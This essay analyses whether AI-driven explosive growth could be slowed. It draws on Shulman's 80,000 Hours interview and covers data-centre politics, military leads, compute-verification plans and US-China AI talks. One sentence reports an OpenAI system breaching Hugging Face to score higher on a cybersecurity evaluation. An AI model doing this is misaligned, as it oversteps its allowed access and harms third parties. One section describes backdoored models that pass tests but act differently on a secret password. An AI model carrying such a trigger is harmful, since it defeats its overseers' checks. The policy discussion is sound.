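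Poorer places seem more willing to accept data centres, as we would expect from Shulman's argument. In the voter survey that Kump cites, support for a local data centre was highest in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi. Meta is spending more than $50 billion on a campus in a Louisiana parish where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty. Gutierrez found almost no low-income communities among those that had successfully opposed a project, though poorer communities may have lacked the means to organise. States still compete for the investment. At least 38 offer tax incentives for data centres, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026), although lawmakers in at least 28 states proposed changes to them in 2026.

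The November votes measure what people will accept for today's rewards, not for a tenfold rise in income. A town can expect some jobs and tax revenue, while its residents worry about electricity prices, water and noise. Larger national gains would not automatically change a local vote, though, because a town can refuse a power plant and still benefit if other towns accept theirs. If every town reasoned this way, the country would build none. Shulman's argument applies best to a government that both receives the gains and bears the costs, and that can overrule the towns.

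Some governments have begun to override local rules. A 2025 West Virginia law exempts certified data centres from county and municipal rules, including those on zoning and noise. President Trump has defended the industry against growing local opposition, as Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*. The federal government has had more difficulty overriding state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked for legislation to override them, but the proposed legislation would exempt most state rules on data-centre infrastructure.

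The outcome also depends on what builders may do while a government is deciding. A slow government stops growth if builders need a permit, but allows it if they can build until someone forbids it. In the second case, with output doubling every month, a year's debate would allow it to rise about 4,000-fold, if resources lasted that long. Hinojosa's plan for Texas is to stop approvals first and let the legislature write the rules afterwards. Such a pause could keep up with monthly doublings, but a legislature that had to pass a new law for each new technology could not.

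## Could the leading powers agree to slow down?

A country that bans new factories risks falling behind countries that allow them. An agreement among the leading powers would reduce that risk, and Wiblin told Shulman in the 80,000 Hours interview that explosive growth might make people want one. With incomes 10 or 100 times higher than a couple of years before, people would have far more to lose from the upheaval. Wiblin called safety something of a luxury good, which people want more of as they get richer. Governments might then agree to slow down, and better monitoring would help them check whether others kept their promises.

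Simple arithmetic supports Wiblin. Suppose a person gains equally from every doubling of income, and values being alive at today's income as much as ten such gains. They should accept up to a 1 in 11 risk of death for the next doubling. After ten doublings, they should accept at most a 1 in 21 risk for another. The figure of ten is arbitrary, but with any figure the acceptable risk falls as people get richer. Slowing down only delays the next doubling, so the risk worth taking to avoid that delay is smaller still.

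### Shulman's concessions and his reply

Shulman agreed with much of this. At the maximum speed, he said, fixed election cycles of four or five years would be absurd, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office today because the next election was not yet due. Dangerous technologies might also arrive before the defences against them. If biological weapons became very effective for a time, governments would have little chance to respond.

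Shulman thought even someone strongly in favour of growth might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. A decade's worth of technical progress would then take six months or a year rather than one month. He had "reasonable hope" that the world would avoid going at the maximum possible speed if doing so made the transition much harder to manage.

Shulman doubted that governments would restrict growth severely. Many voters would demand a little more expansion if they knew it would bring cures for deadly diseases. About 60 million people die each year, so even a short delay could mean many more deaths. But this is a better argument for medical research than for industrial growth in general. An agreement could limit new power plants and chip factories while existing AI systems worked on cancer, although those systems could also design weapons.

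Shulman put more weight on military competition. People who want to slow down for safety also have reason to fear a rival that does not, so concern about safety can support either slowing down or pressing ahead. He thought a significant slowdown was possible if the great powers could settle their fears about one another's military advantage. But it would take far more cooperation than restricting nuclear power, which individual countries could do alone.

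### What a lead would be worth

Shulman pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which weapons a few decades more advanced let the American-led coalition inflict hundreds of casualties for each one it suffered. Explosive growth could create a similar technological gap in a year or two and also multiply the amount of equipment. A leading state might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. A state one or two years behind might lose that ability, and the leader could then disarm it with few casualties on either side. Wiblin added that leaders would have fewer moral qualms about an attack that killed hardly anyone.

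The leader might not need to attack. Most of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and no state owns the high seas, the Moon or the asteroids. A stock of machines that doubles 12 times in a year becomes 4,096 times as large. By the time a rival one year behind had the same technology, the leader's robots could already occupy the Moon and the asteroids. The leader would then have turned a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but Shulman worried that it might not stop a state from building there first.

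Governments could reduce this temptation by dividing the resources in advance. Shulman mentioned that states might allocate rights to release heat on Earth by population or past economic output, and that each could receive a share of the wealth in space. A state with a guaranteed share would gain less by arriving first, if it trusted the others to respect the division.

It is less certain that a lead would let one state disarm another. A much larger economy is not enough by itself, since North Korea's nuclear weapons still deter an attack by the United States, whose economy is roughly a thousand times larger. Shulman's argument also requires the leader to find and destroy weapons faster than the other side can hide them. Nobody can test this beforehand, and a government might join the race simply because it cannot rule the danger out.

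Shulman still saw room for a deal while nobody knows who will win, because each side probably fears being helpless more than it wants to dominate. Suppose a government values dominance at +1, helplessness at −3 and a secure balance at 0. With an even chance of winning, racing is worth −1 on average, which is worse than the balance. The government should race only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 75 per cent. A deal is therefore easiest before either side has a clear lead, and Shulman wanted states to agree on verification and enforcement well before they needed them.

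### How quickly a cheat would pull ahead

Suppose two equal powers agree that their economies may double once a year, but one breaks the agreement by doubling every month. After m months, the power that kept the agreement has grown by a factor of 2^(m/12) and the other by 2^m, so the one that cheated is 2^(11m/12) times as large as the one that didn't.

| Months of cheating | Growth of the honest power | Growth of the cheat | Size of the cheat relative to the honest power |
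|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06-fold | 2-fold | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 1.19-fold | 8-fold | 6.7 times |
| 6 | 1.41-fold | 64-fold | 45 times |
| 12 | 2-fold | 4,096-fold | 2,048 times |

If one power cheated and its economy began doubling every month, inspectors would have to catch it within weeks to keep that economy from becoming twice as large as its rival's. The rival would also have to respond quickly, because matching the cheater's growth rate would stop the ratio from rising but would not reduce it. If the rival took one month to discover the cheating and two more to decide what to do, the cheater's economy would by then be 6.7 times as large as its own.

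No country could hide a doubling of its whole economy, because satellites would show the new mines and power plants. A secret programme would have to start small. If it began with 1 per cent of the country's industry and doubled every month, it would take about seven months to match the entire economy of a rival that kept to the agreement, and it would become easier to detect as it grew. Software is harder to monitor, so a state could obey a limit on factories while developing better AI in its existing data centres, and then leave the agreement with a technological lead.

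### Checking a rival's AI

In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman explained why it is hard to know what a rival's AI would do. A developer can train a model to behave normally in every test but differently when it receives a secret password. Ordinary software already has this problem. Russian or Chinese experts can examine Windows, but they cannot reliably find every flaw that might give American intelligence access.

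Wiblin suggested that each side could hand over its code and training data so that the other could retrain the model and compare the results. Shulman thought this would help, but programmers have planted hidden flaws even in software whose code anyone can read. The leading state might also refuse to share its model, because the model would be its main bargaining advantage.

Shulman's partial solution relies on arguments often being easier to check than to come up with. The weaker state's AI could question the stronger state's AI under strict rules, such as recording every experiment and announcing in advance what it will test. This might make it hard for the more capable system to maintain a lie. It would probably work better for questions about the number of chips in a data centre than about a model's hidden loyalties.

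An agreement to limit the speed of AI development might only require counting chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, describes a verified slowdown led by the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report the plan's estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and similar equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. According to the plan, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

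That may be true at first, but the hidden 1 per cent would become more useful over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, then after five to nine years 1 per cent of today's computing power could do what all of it can do now. Plan A is supposed to last about a decade, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

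The agreement could also make a later race faster, because countries would keep adding computing power while it was in force. Kokotajlo proposes that if the agreement collapses, the data centres built since it began should be destroyed. But a state that broke the agreement to race would want to keep its data centres, so the other side would need a way to disable them without its consent.

### When a pause is worth most

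In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Shulman did not sign it, although he was sympathetic to a later statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He thought a pause would do the most good once AI was close to automating AI research. Progress would then be fastest and the systems most dangerous, so two years for safety work instead of two months could make an enormous difference. He also thought there would be more political support for a pause by then, because there would be clear evidence of what AI could do.

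An early voluntary pause might make a later one harder, because the companies most worried about AI would stop and the least worried would gain influence. If the United States paused alone, it would lose some of its lead to countries that carried on. The 2023 letter covered only the training of large models, so companies could have kept building chip factories and data centres.

Shulman thought the best outcome might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress while AI was automating AI research. The next best was a race between large international blocs in which the leader was far enough ahead to spend a few extra months, or even a year, on safety. He ranked a close race between companies last. He said he might feel differently about an early pause if it were a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. In the meantime, he favoured measures that would make later regulation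 easier, such as the 2023 US executive order that required developers to report on powerful new models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

This ranking leaves out a drawback of a comfortable lead. The lead gives the leader time for safety work, but it also gives the second-place state a reason to sabotage or attack the leader before the gap grows. Wiblin raised a similar worry in the first part of the interview, that a country might treat a rival's sudden growth as almost a hostile act.

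### Would people want such speed?

The listener who questioned the value of robot tutors also argued that people would not choose explosive growth if they had time to reflect on it. In the listener's view, most people prefer gradual change. They also want to earn their place in a community and to depend on one another, which would be harder if machines supplied almost everything for free. But the listener thought that explosive growth was fairly likely if current trends continued, and that it would probably be a calamity. The argument is mainly about what people ought to choose, so it gives little reason to expect a slowdown.

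A commenter replied that explosive growth means a large pay rise for an individual, and that few people earning $100,000 would object to earning $300,000 two years later unless they saw a serious risk in it. The listener answered that some people give up higher incomes to keep the life they know, for example by staying in the Rust Belt instead of moving to a richer coastal city.

The pay rise in this example is slow by Shulman's standards. Tripling in two years is growth of 73 per cent a year, less than the yearly doubling that he thought even enthusiasts might accept. If incomes doubled every month, $100,000 would become $300,000 in about seven weeks. The example is good evidence that people would welcome the growth that a joint slowdown might still allow, but it is little evidence of the maximum speed. The commenter also made an exception for grave risks, which are what Wiblin expected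 to worry people.

Polls have repeatedly found that more US adults are concerned about AI than excited about it, but people can be concerned without wanting slower progress. The polls were also taken before AI had brought any large rise in incomes, so support for a slowdown could fall once people had more to gain from faster progress.

Some people in the industry want the option of slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

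An OpenAI system recently breached the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training in response. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt. This fits Wiblin's prediction that frightening events would increase the demand for safety, though one company can pause far more easily than countries can agree on a treaty.

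### What governments have agreed so far

Formal talks can be slow. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and more than a decade later they still have not agreed on a treaty. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 17-million-fold in two years if resources allowed, so a treaty on growth would have to be ready before the growth began.

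Two governments can move faster than a large conference. Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026) found little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the superpowers. At a summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026) writes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

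Later that month the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The September statements commit the countries only to exchanging views on risks and benefits and to setting up the incident channel (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government has accepted a limit on the speed of AI development or economic growth. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

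### A slowdown that is still explosive

Even if such talks succeeded, growth could remain explosive. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, but its scenario has GDP growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33. Countries would trade a fixed number of permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is now.

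A halt to more advanced AI would not necessarily stop growth either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. But Shulman's argument for explosive growth requires only AI that matches the best humans. If a halt began after such AI existed, companies could still copy it and build robots for it to control, unless the agreement also limited computing power or industry.

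To prevent explosive growth, the powers would have to keep growth at or below 30 per cent a year. After ten years at that limit, output would be about 14 times as large, compared with about 1,000 times under Plan A's limit of one doubling a year. Every country would therefore give up far more income under the stricter agreement and have more to gain by cheating. Plan A puts the chance of even its milder agreement, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.
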